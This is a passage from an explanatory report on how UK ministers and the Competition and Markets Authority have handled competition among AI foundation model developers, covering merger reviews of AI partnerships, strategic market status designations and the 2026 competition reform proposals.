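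Ministers saw growth and competition as compatible. FStech's *Competition watchdog given new strategic steer to prioritise economic growth* quotes Jonathan Reynolds, then Business Secretary, describing the promotion of competition as "fundamental to our growth mission". The government argued that competition encourages innovation and investment, but that slow or unpredictable investigations can discourage both. This argument has some force in AI. A new data centre can give smaller developers somewhere to train their models, and a company may build it elsewhere if it cannot predict how the regulator will behave.

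Much of the investment comes from companies the CMA might need to investigate. Vallance had told the Lords that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave had together committed more than £10 billion to the UK. A government that wants such investment has a reason to hope for a lenient regulator, even if no company lobbies for one.

The steer mentioned AI only in a request that the CMA support the action plan while using its new digital powers, and did not specifically address competition in foundation models. The instruction to avoid duplication could make the CMA less likely to investigate developers already under scrutiny in the United States or the European Union.

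The steer preserved the CMA's legal duty to act independently, however. Ministers also committed to respond to recommendations from its market investigations within 90 days, and to accept them unless there were compelling reasons not to. This would make it harder for ministers to ignore any CMA recommendation to change the market for foundation models.

In January 2026 the government's consultation *Refining our competition regime* proposed changes to the law, including clearer rules on which mergers the CMA could investigate and stronger powers to examine algorithms. Ministers would also get a formal role in more of the CMA's guidance. The most disputed proposal would move decisions on in-depth merger and market cases from independent panel members to committees of the CMA's board.

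The CMA welcomed the proposals as refinements but warned that more fundamental changes were unnecessary and could create uncertainty. The law firm Linklaters, by contrast, called them "far-reaching" in its *Thirty-first Platypus Post*. The consumer group Which? (2026) thought some could be improvements but found too little evidence for several. Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* asked how well insulated merger decisions would be if ministers gained influence over guidance while the independent groups disappeared.

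That question matters for foundation models because a decision about a leading AI company could affect investment that ministers want. But the proposed structure had a precedent, since the CMA already uses committees of its board for decisions under the new digital markets law.

The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech on 13 May 2026. Menon (2026), in *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill*, called the plan to change the panel system controversial. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* noted that ministers had not yet published their formal response to the consultation. Ministers said the bill would protect the CMA's independence and make it more accountable to Parliament, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026).

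Andy Burnham's government took over that summer and first faced parliamentary scrutiny in September (Ghazi, 2026, *What is Before Parliament?*). At the end of October, the consultation's official page still listed the responses as under analysis.

The CMA has continued to work with ministers on new AI products. In November 2026 it and other regulators wrote to ministers about personal AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Eight days later, when Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK, the CMA (2026) reminded companies that consumer protection law applied to such products. The statement covered fair treatment of customers and did not assess competition between the developers of the underlying models.

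| Recommendation | Ministers' reply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make competition an explicit policy objective | Donelan said it was already a core objective for digital markets; Vallance supported fair and open competition | Partly met. Neither minister committed to the checks that Stowell described |
| Keep foundation models under close review with the CMA | Donelan promised to keep working closely with the CMA | Contact continues, but the CMA's November 2026 statement on Muse concerned consumer protection |
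| Strengthen governance against capture | Donelan pointed to in-house expertise and training for regulators | Partly met on expertise. Neither minister promised competition metrics or red teams |
| Disclose how senior figures' conflicts are handled | Donelan described an internal process for declarations | Largely met on disclosure. DSIT had published key figures' conflicts by November 2024, but ministers had not promised the six-month deadline |
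| Give researchers and smaller businesses fair access to computing power | Both ministers cited new public supercomputers | Capacity has grown, but neither minister set out terms for smaller businesses |
| Explore a sovereign language model | Donelan rejected developing one "at this stage"; Vallance called the idea crucial but made no commitment | Policy has moved towards investment in UK AI companies |

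## What the competition regulator did after the report

On 11 April 2024, ten weeks after the Lords report came out, the CMA updated its 2023 study of foundation models. It had begun this work before the Lords report, studying the models from May 2023 and looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI from that December. By April 2024, however, it had become noticeably more worried.

### Three linked risks

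In 2023 the CMA declined to say how likely concentration was. Seven months later its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the regulator had started out curious and now had "real concerns", according to a CMA press release.

In its update, the CMA described three connected risks. A company that controls chips, data or scarce expertise could restrict rivals' access to them. A company with a popular phone system, search engine or office package could steer its users towards its own AI services. Partnerships with model developers could help large companies extend their power from one market into another. All three risks could arise with Microsoft, which ran a large cloud business, owned Windows and Office, and had a partnership with OpenAI.

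The large companies also had a motive to shape AI's development as well as sell it, because AI might disrupt their existing businesses. The CMA described what these companies could do and did not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted over 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The total indicates how closely connected the industry was, but not how many of the deals were harmful. The CMA accepted that independent developers might need such deals to succeed, but suspected that some companies had structured their deals to avoid merger rules. It said it would worry most about deals involving very capable models, a partner that was already powerful in a related market, or one partner influencing the other's decisions.

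The CMA's final principles had six headings instead of seven, because the CMA merged flexibility into choice. The CMA also added, under three of the headings, that powerful partnerships should not reduce other companies' ability to compete.

Later that month, in a strategic update on AI, the CMA (2024) said it "fully" endorsed the Lords committee's call for an explicit competition objective. It gave a similar reason to the committee's, that rules could become so burdensome that only larger firms could comply. The endorsement came before ministers answered Baroness Stowell's letter in May.

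The CMA promised a paper on AI chips and a further update on foundation models in autumn 2024. In July it issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI with the European Commission and two US agencies, according to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024). It does not appear to have carried out another full review of foundation models since. Most of its later work has concerned particular deals and companies.

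### When a partnership counts as a merger

UK merger law covers more than takeovers. The CMA can review a deal if it creates a "relevant merger situation", which depends on three things:

1. **Control.** One company must gain at least "material influence" over the other, meaning an ability to affect its commercial policy. The higher levels are de facto control, where it can decide that policy, and full legal control. A move from one level to a higher one also counts.
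2. **Size.** In 2024, the target needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together needed at least 25% of the UK supply of some product or service. In the second case, the deal also had to increase that share.
3. **Timing.** The CMA generally has four months from the completion of a deal, or from the time when the important facts become public, to refer it for an in-depth investigation.

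The CMA decides whether a deal could substantially lessen competition only after the deal passes these tests. If the deal fails any of them, the CMA has no merger powers over it, however much harm the deal might do.

A large shareholding is an obvious source of material influence, but the CMA explained in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) that a contract for computing power could also be enough if it made a developer dependent on its supplier. An exclusive contract would be more likely to do this than one that left the developer free to buy elsewhere.

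### The five partnership cases

The CMA applied these tests to five AI deals between May 2024 and March 2025. It assessed the effect on competition in only one.

| Deal | Decision | Control | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No material influence | Not decided | Outside the CMA's merger powers |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Test met | Test met | Reviewed and cleared |
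| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not decided | Failed both tests | Outside the CMA's merger powers |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Failed on turnover; share of supply not decided | Outside the CMA's merger powers |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no rise to de facto control | Not decided | Outside the CMA's merger powers |

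Mistral, a French developer, was the simplest case. Microsoft had put €15 million into bonds that might later convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. Mistral bought most of its computing power from other suppliers and could sell its models through Microsoft's competitors.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired several staff from Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, including its chief executive, and made related agreements with the company. The CMA treated this as a merger, although Microsoft did not buy Inflection. It found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition from the loss of a rival to Microsoft, according to the summary of its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. Linklaters noted that Inflection had only a limited presence in the UK. Unlike the other four decisions,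 this clearance was a finding about competition.

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, became its primary cloud provider and gained the right to consult and advise its managers on significant business issues. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did not decide whether this arrangement gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic, because the deal met neither size threshold for a merger review. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies met the 25% share-of-supply test. The PYMNTS headline *UK's CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won't Lessen Competition in AI* overstated the outcome, because the CMA had not decided whether the partnership would lessen competition.

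The CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, had argued that a 25% share was implausible because the CMA had identified over 300 competitors in foundation models (CCIA, 2024). That figure is misleading because the CMA had counted over 330 known models, and a single developer can release dozens. The association was still right about the result.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, held similar consultation rights at Anthropic. This time the CMA did decide the question of influence, finding that Google did not have enough. Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. The CMA recorded in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that it first learned of these rights in April 2024, during the Amazon case, although the earliest version of the agreement containing them dated from October 2022.

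### Microsoft and OpenAI

The most important case began in November 2023, when OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow, and OpenAI reinstated him within days. The CMA suspected that Microsoft's role in his return showed it had gained more control over OpenAI.

According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had invested over $13 billion, held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, and had been its exclusive supplier of computing power. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence, but later gave examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019. The admission suited Microsoft because the time limit for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed, and only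 a rise to de facto control could bring the partnership within the CMA's powers.

The CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. In January 2025, while the case was still open, the companies changed their contract so that OpenAI could get more of its computing power elsewhere. The change reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft and was a major factor in the decision.

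The CMA stated that the result did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership. DIGIT reported that Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned against reading the result as a "clean bill of health".

In January 2025, after most of these cases, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) raised the turnover threshold to £100 million. It also added a test for deals in which one company has at least a 33% share of a UK market and UK turnover above £350 million. The other company needs a link to the UK, but the two do not have to compete. A partnership between a large cloud company and a small developer could therefore meet the size requirements more easily now, although the CMA would still have to show material influence.

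### Strategic market status

The DMCC Act also lets the CMA make rules for a powerful company without waiting for a deal or a breach of the law. It must first give the company strategic market status (SMS) in a particular digital activity, such as internet search.

The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, and the CMA has to look at least five years ahead when judging this. It must also have a position of strategic significance, for example because many other businesses depend on it. Its turnover must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

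Designation lasts five years and is not a finding of wrongdoing. It allows the CMA to set conduct requirements for the designated company, such as a ban on favouring its own products, and to order wider changes to a market. The CMA can test the company's algorithms and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. The company must also report some acquisitions before completing them.

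#### Google search

The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews (the written summaries above search results) and AI Mode (which answers questions in a conversation). It excludes the separate Gemini assistant, although the CMA said it would keep that decision under review. The rules can therefore apply to a model in one product but not to the same model in another.

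In January 2026 the CMA proposed rules that would let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews without disappearing from ordinary search results. This also matters for competition between model developers. Other developers may have to pay for material that Google can obtain because websites need to stay in its search engine. The CMA also wanted choice screens on Android phones and in the Chrome browser, so that people could pick a search provider instead of accepting Google by default.

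#### Cloud computing

The CMA's cloud investigation examined the supply of computing power. In January 2025, the CMA provisionally found that the UK cloud markets were highly concentrated, with Microsoft and Amazon among the largest providers, and it cited these findings in its OpenAI decision. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also had strong positions in the specialised computing power that AI developers use. But access to leading models was not yet a strong reason for customers to choose one cloud provider over another, so there was little evidence that AI partnerships were already distorting that choice.

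The final decision, in July 2025, recommended that the CMA prioritise SMS investigations into Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services. The Microsoft investigation that followed in 2026 was into its business software but also covered its cloud licensing practices, according to The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft's business software over competition concerns* (2026).

#### Microsoft's business software

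On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft in business software. Salvador (2026) reported in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* that more than one million UK businesses and public bodies use the products concerned. The CMA thought Microsoft made it too difficult for customers to switch, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*.

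AI is part of the case because Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into this software. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the CMA is examining both bundling and the position of Copilot's rivals. Suppose an office already pays for Word, Outlook and Teams. A rival assistant might use a better model but be much less useful if it could not read the office's documents and calendars as easily as Copilot can. If Copilot also came in the same package, the office would have to pay extra for the rival.

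Telecompaper (2026) reported in *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* that possible remedies include limits on bundling and easier ways for developers to connect their products to Microsoft's. The CMA would have to consult separately before imposing either. AI had already featured in responses to the investigation that summer. In *The £1,100 lock-in*, Adshead (2026) thought it could define digital competition in the UK for a generation.

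The CMA has not yet designated Microsoft as having strategic market status (SMS) in business software. The consultation closed in November, and the CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

In its April 2024 update, the CMA named search, mobile devices and productivity software as routes to customers that it might investigate under the new powers. It has since designated Google in search and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms, and has proposed to designate Microsoft. It has moved more slowly on computing power, which the update also named.

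### Could the CMA designate a model developer?

A hypothetical company makes only foundation models. It earns £1.5 billion a year in the UK, supplies 60% of the model access that UK businesses buy, and has no older product such as a search engine.

The DMCC Act does not require an older product. Supplying models over the internet is a digital activity, and the company's UK turnover is high enough. The company would probably also have strategic significance, because thousands of businesses would rely on its models.

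Market power would be harder to show, because a 60% share would be weak evidence if customers could easily leave. The CMA would also need to show that the developer's position was likely to last. That would be difficult if a rival had overtaken the developer for part of the previous year, but easier if the developer had kept its lead through several generations of models and customers had stayed despite price rises.

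A consumer assistant might be a more likely candidate than a model sold to businesses, because people would find it harder to leave an assistant that remembers years of their conversations and has access to their email and bank account.

The turnover test could also delay action. The CMA put OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2024 at about $3.5 billion, far below the £25 billion threshold. OpenAI would have needed more than a third of that revenue to come from the UK to pass the alternative £1 billion UK test. It almost certainly could not have been designated that year, even though customers surveyed for the CMA's cloud investigation considered its models the best available.

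### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The OpenAI case took 15 months and ended without a judgment on competition. The formal inquiry lasted only one day, from 4 to 5 March 2025, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), but it followed more than a year of preliminary work. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics suggested government pressure for growth might have influenced the result. They had some reason for suspicion, since ministers had replaced the CMA's chair that January. However, the CMA based its legal reasoning on real changes to the contract, which can explain the result without political pressure.

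Those changes also support the case for waiting. If the CMA had ruled in early 2024, it would have judged an exclusive arrangement that the companies loosened a year later to meet OpenAI's demand for computing power. Ronan Scanlan, a competition lawyer quoted by Steptoe, questioned whether long merger investigations were the best way to understand emerging markets. He also worried that the Inflection decision would leave many companies wondering whether hiring a team could count as a merger.

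But the CMA can lose its chance to act if it waits. It did not investigate Microsoft's first investment in 2019 because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. By the time OpenAI mattered commercially, it was too late to review that deal. Waiting is therefore easier to defend for SMS than for mergers, because the CMA can designate a company whenever the evidence becomes strong enough but usually has only months to challenge a deal. It could still open a market investigation or pursue an abuse of dominance case, though both take a long time.

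Staffing may also affect how quickly the CMA acts. The Lords committee recorded that the CMA had nine data scientists, three data engineers, 20 technologists and no specialists in AI governance. In April 2024 the CMA reported over 80 people in its data and technology unit and around 70 in its Digital Markets Unit. It planned to have about 200 people working on the new digital markets regime at its launch. These larger totals include behavioural scientists, forensics specialists and other staff whom the committee did not count, so they aren't evidence that the CMA's AI expertise had grown several times over. They also predate the regime, so they don't show how many people the CMA has now.

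Another criticism is that the CMA reaches foundation models mainly through older markets such as search and office software. The CMA has a good reason to start there, because it has years of evidence about power in those markets and very little about lasting power in models. Independent developers could also benefit, since they need to reach people who already use Google's and Microsoft's products. But these rules would do little for customers if an independent developer became dominant.
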